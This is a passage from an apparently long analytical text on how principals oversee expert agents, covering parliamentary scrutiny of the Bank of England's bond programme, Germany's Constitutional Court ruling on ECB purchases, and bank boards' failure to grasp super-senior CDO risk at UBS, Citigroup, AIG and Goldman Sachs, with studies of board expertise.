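The Bank pays no interest on banknotes, so it earns money by issuing them and passes the profit to the Treasury. The Bank acknowledged that it would have earned some of this income without quantitative easing. The added income probably explains most of the improvement between August and November, but a legislator who saw only the two headline ranges might think the programme had become far cheaper in three months. All three estimates leave out the effect on jobs and growth, which the Bank considers the main benefit.

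### The Lords inquiry of 2021

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into quantitative easing in 2021, partly because the policy had not received enough scrutiny, according to Scottish Financial Review's *UK Central Bank ‘addicted’ to £875bn bond-buying* (2021). The bond purchases were then in their thirteenth year. The committee's chairman, Lord Forsyth, called this the first major parliamentary inquiry into any central bank's programme.

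Most of the committee's members knew little about quantitative easing when the inquiry began. Lord Monks, a former trade union leader, told the Lords that it had been "a voyage of discovery" for most of them (Hansard, 2021). He named Lord King as a notable exception. King had been governor of the Bank when the purchases began, so the committee's best-informed member had helped to design the policy. A professor served as special adviser, and the committee took evidence from economists in Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan.

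The committee's unanimous report of July 2021 concluded that quantitative easing had calmed markets in a crisis but had done little for growth. It also found that the Bank's understanding of the policy had not kept up with the size of the programme. Ben Bernanke, who had run the American version, had joked in 2014 that quantitative easing "works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory". The Bank was unsure how large the effects were and how they reached the wider economy, so fuller disclosure could not have given Parliament that knowledge.

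But the committee thought the Bank could explain far more than it did. It asked the Bank to publish how it calculated the amount of bonds needed to meet a given objective, and whether each round of purchases had achieved its aim. It noted that central banks' research tended to be more favourable to the policy than academic research. Many large investors believed the Bank had bought gilts during the pandemic to keep the government's borrowing cheap, and the committee blamed this perception partly on poor communication.

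The Bank replied in September 2021 that the belief was "unsubstantiated", since investors' expectations of future inflation had stayed stable. It said research showed that quantitative easing had stronger effects on growth and inflation than the committee had acknowledged, and it promised more research and simpler explanations. Lord Fox, a committee member, objected to the Bank repeatedly arguing that things would have been worse without the purchases. He told the Lords that if quantitative easing were a new drug, the evidence so far would not win it approval. In January 2021, the Bank's own evaluation office had recommended that the Bank improve its technical understanding of the policy.

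The Lords committee had urged the Bank to justify continuing its purchases to the end of 2021 and to explain why it expected higher inflation to be brief. The Bank published more on inflation, though Forsyth doubted that it was responding to the committee. In November, three of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee voted to end the purchases early, but the majority prevailed and the programme was completed as planned. Inflation then surged, and the peers' question looked justified, although Monks had attributed the early rise to fuel and supply shortages, not quantitative easing.

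The Bank was entitled to disagree, because Parliament had deliberately given it control of monetary policy. The secrecy of the indemnity, the contract that committed taxpayers to cover the losses, is harder to defend. Parliament is responsible for public spending, and its members do not need a theory of bond markets to read a contract. The committee called the Treasury's refusal to publish it "extraordinary". Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, still refused, citing "operational sensitivity".

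### Questions about the bond sales

The Bank of England stopped replacing maturing gilts in February 2022 and began selling gilts that November. The Commons Treasury Committee examined the sales and was "disappointed" that the Bank and the government had not fully accepted its recommendations, according to Maddock-Jones in *Treasury Committee 'disappointed' BoE and government have not fully accepted its QT advice*.

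In December 2025 the same committee asked who at the Bank made which decisions. Bailey, Lombardelli and Ramsden (2026) replied for the Bank that the Monetary Policy Committee decides how fast to shrink the portfolio, while the Bank's executives decide which gilts to sell and when. The executives must seek value for money, but the Monetary Policy Committee does not set policy on that basis. All three signatories belong to both groups. MPs learned from the reply who was responsible for each decision, and that an argument about cost to taxpayers would not by itself change the pace.

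MPs returned to the losses at a hearing in 2026. Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns inflation risks are “on the upside”* reports that they asked why the Bank was handing banknote profits to the Treasury while the Treasury covered the Bank's losses. Bailey answered that an 1844 law required the Bank to hand over the profits, and that central banks elsewhere offset the two sums. He said that copying them would make no economic difference, but admitted that the British arrangement was "quite painful" politically.

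On 16 September 2026 the Monetary Policy Committee slowed the reduction from £70 billion a year to an average of £46 billion, including annual sales of £20 billion, and aims to finish by the end of 2034. The Bank will also keep £120 billion of the longest-dated gilts to back banknotes. In *How has Bank of England changed its bond sale programme?*, Lyon (2026) called the overhaul unexpected and potentially far more consequential than that month's decision on Bank Rate.

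MPs' complaints may have contributed, but the timing does not prove it. A year earlier, when the Bank changed the mix of gilts it sold, it cited weaker demand for long-dated ones. To separate the MPs' influence from the market's, an investigator would need to know what the Bank would have done if the committee had stayed silent.

The chancellor has the formal power to limit the portfolio's size. In HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2026), dated 5 May, the chancellor cut the limit from £555 billion to £524.9 billion, the amount Bailey had reported that the Bank held. Since 2022, chancellors have lowered the limit every six months as the holdings fell, so it has no effect on the pace of sales. If the Bank wanted to start buying again, the chancellor would first have to raise the limit.

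### What studies of hearings measure

*Central Banks in Parliaments* (Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet, 2020) uses computer text analysis to identify the topics and score the tone of hearings of the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2019. The tone was more negative when inflation was further from the central bank's aim and when economic uncertainty was higher. When unemployment was high, the hearings dealt less with price stability.

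Legislators therefore seem to pay attention to the results they asked for, which is what a mandate is supposed to encourage. But a central bank that misses its target has its own reasons to change policy. If a hostile hearing comes before a rate increase, high inflation may have caused both. Showing that legislators control the bank would require cases where inflation was similar but legislators pressed the bank differently, and the bank then acted differently.

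In *The Accountability Gap* (2022), Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, Christopher Dann and Jacob Chapman examined reciprocity between legislators and central bankers in Britain and the United States during the financial crisis, meaning whether the two sides responded to each other or talked past each other. British committees came closer to a genuine exchange, while members of Congress more often used their time with the Federal Reserve's chairman to talk about other matters.

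A member of parliament who follows up when an official is evasive is more likely to expose a weak answer, and officials who expect this may think harder before they decide. Reciprocity, meaning how far members and officials respond to each other's points, is therefore more closely related to parliamentary control than tone is. But a central banker can answer every question thoughtfully without changing policy.

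Other researchers have compared the questions that legislators put to the ECB and the Federal Reserve during the Covid-19 pandemic. The questions show what legislators wanted to know or change, but similar questions can put very different pressure on the two banks. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers by ordinary law. In December 2020 it barred the Federal Reserve from restarting several emergency lending programmes with money that Congress had provided that spring. The European Parliament cannot amend the treaty that sets the ECB's mandate, so its members can criticise the ECB but have little to threaten it with.

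The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years. Researchers could search them for decisions that officials changed, or proposals they dropped, because of what Congress had said or might say. This would take longer than scoring the tone of hearings but would give much better evidence of control.

### The German court's demand for reasons

In March 2015 the ECB began buying euro-area government bonds, and by late 2019 it and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of them. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, carried out a large share of the purchases. A group of German citizens complained to the country's Constitutional Court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy, the only field in which Germany had given it power. The German judges first referred the case to the European Union's Court of Justice, which upheld the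 programme in December 2018.

On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled by seven votes to one that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had exceeded their powers. The judges applied proportionality, a familiar legal test of whether a measure's benefits justify the harm it does, and did not try to work out how many bonds the ECB should have bought. In their view the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation goal against the effects on public debt, savers, pensions, house prices and the survival of failing companies on cheap credit. They called the Court of Justice's lenient review "not comprehensible", referring to its legal reasoning rather than the economics.

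The Constitutional Court gave the ECB's Governing Council three months to adopt a new decision showing that it had done this weighing. Otherwise the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. The judges also held that the German government and parliament had violated the complainants' rights by failing to challenge the ECB earlier.

Many economists thought the judges had misunderstood the subject. Monetary policy works by changing the returns to saving and the cost of borrowing, so lower interest for savers is part of how it raises inflation rather than a separate side effect. European law relies on a distinction between monetary and economic policy that is hard to draw in economics. A lay judge can demand reasons without being an expert in economics, but needs some understanding of it to decide which reasons are relevant.

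The ECB maintained that it answered only to the Court of Justice, so it supplied its reasons indirectly. Its Governing Council discussed proportionality at its meeting of 3–4 June and published an account three weeks later. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament. On 2 July a large majority in the Bundestag, the lower house, accepted that the ECB had met the Constitutional Court's requirements. In April 2021 the court rejected applications from complainants who said the ECB had not.

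The purchases continued throughout. At the same June meeting, the ECB added €600 billion to a separate pandemic programme, which the ruling did not cover. The judges got the reasons they had demanded, but there is little sign that having to give them changed how many bonds the ECB bought. The ruling may have had more effect on procedure. When the ECB revised its strategy in July 2021, it said its decisions would include an assessment of proportionality and side effects.

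Judge Walton had made the NSA repair its phone-records system by withholding access until it did. The German judges had less power because they could give orders to the Bundesbank but not to the ECB, and even those orders would have brought German law into conflict with European law. The European Commission began legal action against Germany over the ruling in June 2021 and dropped it that December, after the German government formally acknowledged the primacy of EU law and promised to use its influence to avoid another such ruling.

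## Bank boards and mortgage derivatives before 2008

A bank's directors can demand any document, refuse any line of business and dismiss any executive, which gives them more power over its traders than a parliament has over a central bank. Yet in 2007 several of the world's largest banks lost billions of dollars on securities that their boards had barely noticed, because nearly everyone from the trading desk upward thought they were almost riskless. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created to investigate the crash, listed "dramatic breakdowns in corporate governance" among the causes.

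Several layers of management usually separate a board from a trading desk. The directors supervise a chief executive, who supervises the head of the investment bank, who supervises the desk's managers. Each is the principal of the next, and the board hears about a trade only if everyone in between thinks it is worth mentioning.

### How bankers made AAA securities out of BBB ones

A bank sells mortgages to investors by pooling thousands of them and issuing bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' payments. It divides the bonds into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, and holders of the bottom tranche take the first losses. Rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid, gave the top tranches AAA, their best grade, and those near the bottom BBB or worse. The lower tranches were hard to sell.

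Bankers solved this by creating a buyer, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, explains that bankers pooled BBB and similar tranches from many mortgage bonds and issued new tranches against the pool. Although the pool was largely low-grade bonds, the rating agencies gave most of the new tranches AAA ratings because they believed that if one bond failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

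The super-senior tranche, at the top, lost money only after all the other tranches were worthless. It paid so little interest that few outsiders wanted it, and the banks often kept it.

Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB mortgage bonds of equal size, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing its entire value. Total loss is realistic because these bonds were thin tranches of mortgage pools. A tranche that absorbs losses between 5 and 7 per cent of its pool loses nothing if the pool loses 4 per cent, and everything if the pool loses 8 per cent. The CDO's super-senior tranche covers the last 60 bonds to fail, so it loses money only if more than 40 fail.

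Each bond's overall chance of failing is 10 per cent in every row of the table, so on average 10 bonds fail. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 40 fail is about 1 in 2,000 trillion. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is 1 in 10. The middle rows assume that the bonds fail independently, except that a national housing slump makes every bond more likely to fail.

| Assumption | Correlation between any two bonds | Chance that the super-senior tranche loses money |
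|---|---|---|
| Bonds fail independently | 0 | 1 in 2,000 trillion |
| 1-in-100 slump, in which each bond has a 60% chance of failing | 0.03 | 1 in 100 |
| 1-in-10 slump, in which each bond has a 55% chance of failing | 0.25 | 1 in 10 |
| All the bonds fail together | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.03, which a modeller might round down to zero, makes a loss trillions of times more likely. The size of the loss also varies. In the third row, a slump typically destroys 55 bonds, so the super-senior tranche loses 15 of its 60, while in the last row it loses all 60.

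Without working through the calculations, a director could have asked whether house prices might fall nationwide. The models behind the ratings assigned a very low probability to such a fall, and every approval higher up in the bank depended on those models being right.

Some investors questioned whether pooling mortgage bonds reduced risk. Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. points out in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* that each bond already mixed loans from California, Florida and New York. A pool of many such bonds mixed the same states again, so Shu saw little extra diversification. Paulson bet against the bonds and made enormous profits. People who spotted the flaw could earn more by betting on it than by publicising it, so others could not rely on them for warnings, although the heads of one small fund, Cornwall Capital, did warn the US Securities and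 Exchange Commission about the ratings. American bank regulators issued guidance on the dangers of complex structured finance but left out mortgage CDOs, whose risks they considered relatively straightforward.

### Growth without apparent risk at UBS

UBS, a Swiss bank known for managing the money of the rich, also wanted to be a leading investment bank. According to Fortune's *How UBS came undone*, it began an aggressive attempt to catch up with rivals in bond trading in mid-2005. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the national regulator, reported in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that the board set very ambitious targets for profits and market position but wanted to take little risk. Only a business that seemed to offer growth without risk could satisfy both aims.

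UBS's CDO desk in New York, which never had more than about 40 people, earned fees for building CDOs and kept the super-senior tranches. The whole bank's high credit rating allowed UBS to lend to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, so the desk could borrow for less than even a super-senior tranche paid and keep the difference.

The margin was small, so the positions had to be very large. At a tenth of a percentage point, for example, a desk must hold $50 billion to earn $50 million a year. UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches just before the crisis and wrote them down by $21.7 billion. This was about half of the $42.8 billion that UBS had written off by the middle of 2008, a larger total than at most of its competitors.

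### How the holdings dropped out of the risk reports

UBS measured its trading risk mainly with value at risk and stress tests. Value at risk uses past price movements to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few of its worst days. A stress test estimates the loss in an imagined crisis.

UBS's risk measures, including value at risk, depended on the AAA rating of its super-senior tranches. Risk staff treated the tranches much like other AAA debt, such as government bonds, whose prices seldom move far. Value at risk for the tranches therefore came out near zero, and the tranches disappeared from key internal reports. According to the bank's report to shareholders, summarised in Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the measures also relied on data from five fairly good years.

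Hedging hid the tranches more thoroughly. A hedge is a trade that pays out when another trade loses money. UBS hedged many of its super-senior tranches with contracts that covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses, then reported those positions as fully hedged. If it bought cover for the first 3 per cent of a $1 billion tranche, reports to senior managers would show no exposure. If the tranche then lost 40 per cent of its value, the hedge would pay $30 million and UBS would lose the other $370 million.

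The bank bought fuller cover for other tranches from specialist insurers, but did not allow for the likelihood that a fall in CDO values would ruin the insurers too.

Senior managers at UBS saw only the net figures left after hedging. Until the crisis, they had no concise overview of the bank's total holdings of subprime securities, which were based on loans to borrowers with poor credit. Calculating that total would not have required a model, and a director with no training in finance could have found it alarming.

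UBS had an approval procedure for the thin hedges, but it seems to have been a formality. Staff submitted each transaction separately, after the bank had already acquired the tranche, so approval of the tranche may have been what the Swiss Federal Banking Commission calls a "fait accompli". A review of the whole line of business might have limited its size, but UBS was still preparing such a review in mid-2007.

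UBS's leaders had control over the risks they could see. They repeatedly refused requests to raise risk limits and to approve loans to heavily indebted companies. A cap on the bank's total assets would have given them similar control over the CDO desk without anyone having to understand a CDO. Senior managers discussed such a cap from 2005, but UBS had never treated its size as a measure of risk, and in March 2007 a risk committee again decided to wait. The bank imposed hard limits in the middle of that year.

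Even UBS's emergency reserve depended on ratings. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the bank's explanation that it began buying American asset-backed securities for the reserve in late 2002 or early 2003, after its own credit department downgraded Japan. UBS expected to be able to sell these securities within a month. When it needed to sell them, it could not get an acceptable price and wrote down the reserve by $1.99 billion.

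### What UBS knew before August 2007

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that UBS "was not aware of the extent and the nature" of its exposure until early August 2007. The bank had received several warnings. Its analysts gave clients a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. In May 2007 UBS closed an internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, that had lost money on similar securities. UBS's internal auditors told the risk committee that an AAA-rated CDO tranche, unlike an ordinary AAA bond, could lose its protection suddenly in a falling market. The committee ordered a study of whether the investment bank was running the same risk, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

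Ignorance was also the most convenient explanation for UBS's executives, who would have looked worse if they had known the risks and gambled. The regulator based its investigation partly on an inquiry by UBS itself, which the bank's general counsel and internal auditors wrote up with help from outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The regulator had supervised UBS throughout, so it too had a reason to find that nobody could have foreseen the collapse. But the bank's conduct supports the finding of ignorance, because it kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, while the managers of its bond business considered asking for higher limits to hold still more.

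This was an unusual principal-agent failure because the board and the desk hardly disagreed about the super-senior tranches. Both believed the tranches were safe, so the board had no reason to use its power to overrule the desk.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had violated its legal duty to conduct its business properly. The commission took no action against any individual, though several senior executives had already left, and it described some of the severance payments as "irritating".

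### Citigroup's independent risk chief

Charles Prince, a lawyer who became Citigroup's chief executive in 2003, had tried to guard against a poor understanding of the bank's risks. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he recalled appointing David Bushnell, a former trader, as chief risk officer on what he thought was his first day in charge. Bushnell's predecessor had lacked a detailed understanding of the securities business. Prince also made the risk staff independent of the businesses whose risks they judged, and their pay did not depend on those businesses' profits.

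Bushnell therefore came close to being an independent expert. Prince could also consult Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary and co-head of Goldman Sachs, who chaired the board's executive committee. Rubin's office was next door to Prince's, and they talked three or four times a day when both were in. Rubin had recommended that Citigroup take more risk, provided it managed the risk properly.

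Nestor Dominguez, who helped run Citigroup's CDO desk, said it had started as "eight guys and a Bloomberg [terminal]". The desk funded many of its top tranches by selling commercial paper, debt that the borrower must repay and replace every few days or weeks. This was cheaper than selling long-term bonds, but buyers might stop buying the paper. To reassure them, Citigroup's main bank promised to buy it if nobody else would. This promise, which traders called a liquidity put, in effect left Citigroup with the risk on tranches it had sold. The put brought in regular fees, and the desk believed the bank would never have to honour it.

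Citigroup's committee for new products approved the liquidity puts. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the company considered whether the underlying bonds would pay but overlooked that investors might stop buying commercial paper altogether. The bank's federal regulator knew about the puts. But it was enforcing an order that followed Citigroup's dealings with the failed energy company Enron, and that order covered only whether the bank had a process for reviewing such products. Checking only for a process closely resembles the auditing that Michael Power described.

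Unlike UBS, Citigroup limited its super-senior holdings. Barnes (2010), a risk manager there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the risk department capped their face value, including what the bank held through the liquidity puts. But people who think an asset is nearly riskless will accept a generous cap. In follow-up questions to Citigroup's lawyers, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) quoted the bank's own breakdown of its $55 billion exposure, which in rounded figures was $16 billion in super-senior tranches it owned directly, $27 billion in the puts, and $13 billion in other subprime assets.

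According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Prince learned only in September 2007 that the bank had kept the first two, totaling $43 billion. Earlier notice would probably have made no difference. HousingWire quotes his testimony that being told about $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention".

Closer attention from senior executives did not help much either. Maheras (2010), who had run Citigroup's investment bank, testified that he became involved in the CDO business in early 2007, when the subprime market was already deteriorating. The bank took significant steps to reduce its holdings of the lower-rated tranches, but through the summer and into the autumn Maheras still believed, based on what the experts in the business told him, that the super-senior tranches were safe. City AM's *Citi tells how it lost $50bn* reports that Citigroup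 had also paid an outside consulting firm for a study before expanding in mortgage securities. The bank had plenty of expert advice, but most of it rested on the same assumption that the super-senior tranches were safe.

In February 2008 the federal examiner in charge of large banks wrote to Citigroup that its board "had no effective oversight role" and that risk management had too little authority. The Columbia Journalism Review (2011) notes that eight days later Prince's successor and the auditor, KPMG, vouched for the bank's financial controls in its annual report.

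### AIG's collateral terms

The insurance company AIG made super-senior tranches look even safer. For regular fees, its subsidiary AIG Financial Products promised to reimburse banks for any losses on the tranches, under contracts called credit default swaps. It used a model designed by Gary Gorton, a finance professor at Yale, to help analyse the swaps. The subsidiary was almost certain that the safest tranches would pay in full, and it set nothing aside in case their market value fell.

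That omission was serious because AIG's contracts required it to hand over collateral, even before any losses, if the tranche's market value dropped or a rating agency downgraded AIG. By law, the specialist bond insurers that competed with AIG could not pay anything until losses occurred. Suppose AIG guaranteed a $100 million tranche whose price then fell to $70 million. Under the simplest version of this requirement, AIG would have to give its customer $30 million in cash at once, even if the tranche had never missed a payment. AIG would get the money back if the tranche recovered.

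Goldman Sachs, AIG's largest customer in this business, began demanding collateral in the summer of 2007. Several of AIG's most senior executives said afterwards that they had not known until then about the clause that allowed this. They could easily have understood the danger of promising to pay cash on demand without a model of mortgage defaults. Their problem was therefore ordinary information asymmetry, which a one-page summary of the contracts would have fixed. AIG eventually could not afford the collateral, and the US government rescued it. The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss* puts the cost of the rescue at $180 billion.

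AIG began slowing its sales of this protection in 2006, but banks kept building CDOs and took on more of the risk themselves.

### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs built many of the same securities but lost far less. It revalued its mortgage positions at market prices every day and reported the resulting profits and losses to its finance staff as well as its traders. In December 2006 David Viniar, the chief financial officer, noticed that the mortgage business had lost money for about ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but he called a meeting at which executives decided to cut the firm's exposure.

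A manager who cannot value a CDO can still see ten losses in a row and ask the traders to explain them. But profit and loss figures help only if someone checks that the prices behind them are accurate. A bank that keeps valuing a super-senior tranche at face value will report a small, steady profit until it admits a huge loss. At many commercial and investment banks, the traders had a large say in the prices by which their managers judged them, whereas central banks do not compile their own inflation figures.

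Goldman's caution protected the firm but not necessarily its customers. In 2010 it settled a fraud case over a CDO called Abacus. It admitted that its marketing material was wrong to say an independent manager had chosen the assets without disclosing that Paulson & Co. had helped choose them and was betting against them. Goldman also relied heavily on AIG for protection, and might have collected much less if the government had not rescued AIG.

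### Eleven firms compared

In November 2007, bank and securities regulators from five countries met senior managers at eleven large financial firms, some of which had lost far more than others. Their report, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), did not name individual firms. It concluded that the size of the losses depended most directly on decisions to keep super-senior tranches whose risks the firms did not appreciate.

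| | Firms that fared better | Firms that fared worse |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Doubted them and had their own staff assess the underlying assets | Often accepted them |
| Prices | Tested valuations, sometimes by selling a few assets | Kept super-senior tranches at or near face value |
| Risk measures | Used several, sometimes including total holdings before hedging | Depended on a few, with assumptions that managers did not question |
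| Warnings | Reached the top as early as the summer of 2006 | Reached the top in 2007, when acting on them was already difficult |
| Information | Some used default rates in their own consumer lending to decide how many CDO assets to hold | Departments often kept what they knew to themselves |

Selling a few assets is similar to Judge Bates's sample of NSA messages, because the price a buyer pays for 1 per cent of a holding is good evidence of what the other 99 per cent is worth.

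The Senior Supervisors Group found no firm where the independence of the risk staff was an issue, but at the firms that had greater difficulty, the risk staff dealt less with the people running the businesses. This fits Citigroup's experience. Prince had protected the risk staff from pressure, but their independence did not lead them to doubt the rating.

Top managers at some of the more successful firms had capital markets experience that some of their counterparts at the worst-hit firms lacked. The Senior Supervisors Group wanted management teams with a range of expertise, rather than leaders chosen for their trading experience, because the next crisis might start elsewhere. Later reforms and statistical studies of directors' expertise applied this idea to boards.

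The comparison covers only eleven firms and stops at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The regulators also knew which firms had lost most when they asked about methods, so a firm that had avoided CDOs by luck could easily have credited its own judgement. Still, some large firms had looked at the same market and decided to hold less, which contradicts Prince's defence, reported by HousingWire, that "everyone", including risk managers, regulators and other banks, had believed these securities held virtually no risk.

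### Pay and competition

Many people blame the losses on greed more than on incomprehension. On this view, bankers understood the danger well enough, but they earned bonuses on each year's deals and would not have to repay them if the securities failed later. A bank that stopped making such deals would also have lost business to its rivals.

There is good evidence that pay distorted decisions. Citigroup paid its CDO traders for generating deals, regardless of later losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes an internal document warning that this gave the desk a reason to underprice the liquidity puts. Lanka Business Online reported that UBS admitted its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives" to protect the bank in the long term. Competition also mattered. The Senior Supervisors Group found that the firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under pressure to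 expand quickly or to defend a leading position.

Traders' pay can even explain why the desks kept the super-senior tranches. A bank earned its fees on a CDO only if someone took these tranches, which nobody wanted, and traders who collected their bonuses at the end of the year had little reason to care how the tranches performed later.

It explains less well why the people above them allowed it. Prince gained nothing from not knowing about a $43 billion position that contributed to the loss of his job. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just for a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because few people would leave written evidence of either. But Goldman also paid large bonuses and competed for the same business, and it reduced its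 exposure when the daily figures turned bad.

Bonuses raised *g*, the agent's gain in the deterrence inequality, while the AAA rating kept *d*, the chance that anyone would recognise the risk, close to zero. With *d* that low, even a modest bonus would have been enough to make the CDO business attractive, though lower bonuses would have made it less tempting.

Much of the competitive pressure at UBS came from its board, which had asked for higher profits and a better position against rivals. Until mid-2007, the CDO desk appeared to be helping with both. Profit is a worse target than inflation for a principal who cannot follow the work, because traders can raise profits for years by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. UBS booked the income from its super-senior tranches immediately, but the board had no comparable figure for possible later losses.

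## Whether directors with financial expertise did better

After the losses of 2007 and 2008, many critics said that bank directors had not understood derivatives and that banks should appoint directors who did. Economists have since compared banks with more and less expert boards. A study of large German banks found that those with more expert boards lost less. But in the United States, banks with more expert boards took more risk and did worse in the crisis. Other researchers have studied the power of a bank's risk staff, which may matter at least as much as the board's expertise.

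### Experience on German boards

Large German banks have a management board, which runs the bank, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions, three about education, six about experience in finance and five about experience in management. One of the finance questions was whether the member had ever worked in US financial markets. Hau and Thum then compared each board's average scores with its bank's losses from January 2007 to September 2008, for the 25 banks whose losses they could establish.

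Only experience in finance had a statistically significant link to losses; business degrees and management careers showed no clear link. Hau and Thum calculate that losses, relative to the bank's assets, were 46 per cent lower when the board had one standard deviation more financial experience. They read a difference in logarithms directly as a percentage, and the exact figure is about 37 per cent, which is still large.

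However, 13 of the 29 banks were mainly state-owned, and their boards were very different. The table covers the members who represented the owners but not those who represented employees.

| Owners' representatives who | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |
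| were politicians or senior officials | 6% | 48% |

State-owned banks lost roughly two to three times as much as private banks of the same size. One of them, IKB, lost more than 10 per cent of its assets. Without IKB, the average loss at state-owned banks falls from 1.70 to 0.93 per cent of assets, still twice the private banks' 0.43 per cent.

Inexperienced boards may not have caused this difference. The state-owned banks had been less profitable before the crisis, earning about €40,000 a year per employee against €200,000 at private banks, and a bank with a weak business has more reason to take large risks. Hau and Thum tried to isolate the effect of expertise by using only the differences in board expertise that state ownership and political appointments could explain. This deals with the possibility that reckless chief executives chose ignorant directors, because a chief executive cannot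 choose whether the state owns the bank. But the method works only if state ownership affects losses solely through the board's expertise, and the difference in profits makes that doubtful.

Since 2009 German law has required a supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge and experience to monitor its managers. The financial regulator, BaFin, can check members' qualifications. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024), Hau, Radach and Thum rescored the boards of the 17 surviving banks and found them only slightly more competent in 2023 than in 2008. Boards that had little experience of financial markets in 2008 generally still had little, and state-owned banks remained well behind. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

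### More expertise and more risk in America

Hau and colleagues also list more than a dozen later studies from around the world and report that most of them link expert boards to better results. They omit an important study with contrary results.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, examined US banks with assets of more than $1 billion from 2003 to 2008. They counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked in finance, held a finance post at a non-financial company, taught a related subject or invested professionally. The average share of experts among independent directors rose from 22 to 27 per cent over the period. More than a fifth of the banks had none. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors when the crisis began.

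Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts on their boards had more volatile share prices. Among the larger banks, those with more experts also had less capital to absorb losses. Shares in banks with more experts did better than others in 2006 but worse in 2007 and 2008, when the average bank's shares fell by about 40 per cent. One standard deviation more expertise was associated with a further fall of about 5 percentage points. When Minton and colleagues accounted for differences in property lending and funding, this link disappeared in the full sample but persisted among the larger half of the banks.

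Banks that wanted to take more risk may have recruited more experts. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), rules out one form of this explanation, in which powerful chief executives picked experts who would approve anything. It is harder to rule out that the whole bank, including its shareholders, wanted to take more risk.

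### How both results can be true

An expert director is better at judging a risk but may also be more willing to take it, especially if someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 95 in insured deposits and 5 in shareholders' money. Its managers propose a trade with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 4 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 45.

| | If the trade succeeds | If it fails | On average |
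|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +4 | −5 | +3.1 |
| Deposit insurer | 0 | −40 | −4.0 |
| Total | +4 | −45 | −0.9 |

The trade is bad overall, but shareholders can lose only the 5 they put in. A director who does not understand it might refuse out of caution, or might approve because the managers seem confident. An expert acting for the shareholders would understand it and approve. Expertise raises *d* in the deterrence inequality, the chance of recognising a deviation, but this trade is not a deviation because it suits the shareholders.

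German state governments owned banks and paid to rescue them, so an expert acting for them would have had good reason to refuse the same trade. The risks may also have differed. Several German banks that needed rescuing had, like UBS, bought highly rated American mortgage securities without appreciating the danger, and a more knowledgeable board might have stopped them. In the American study, expertise was linked to thinner capital but not to property lending. Experts understand the risk of thin capital well, and shareholders often like it.

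This explanation does not fit every German bank. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015), Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck studied 200 small regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. These banks belong to their customers and have no outside shareholders. Those with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. The authors suspect that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

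### The standing of the risk officer

Directors meet only a few times a year, while a chief risk officer works on the bank's risks every day. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of risk management at 72 American banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the country's bank assets in 2007. Their index combines the answers to six questions:

- Does the group have a chief risk officer?
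- Is that person an executive officer?
- Is that person among the five best-paid executives?
- How does the risk officer's pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Does any independent director on the board's risk committee have experience in finance?
- Does the committee meet more often than the average?

Ellul and Yerramilli measured the danger of large losses by each group's average share-price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. This was 4.7 per cent for the typical group. For groups scoring one standard deviation higher, it was between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent the following year. Groups that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that result disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size.

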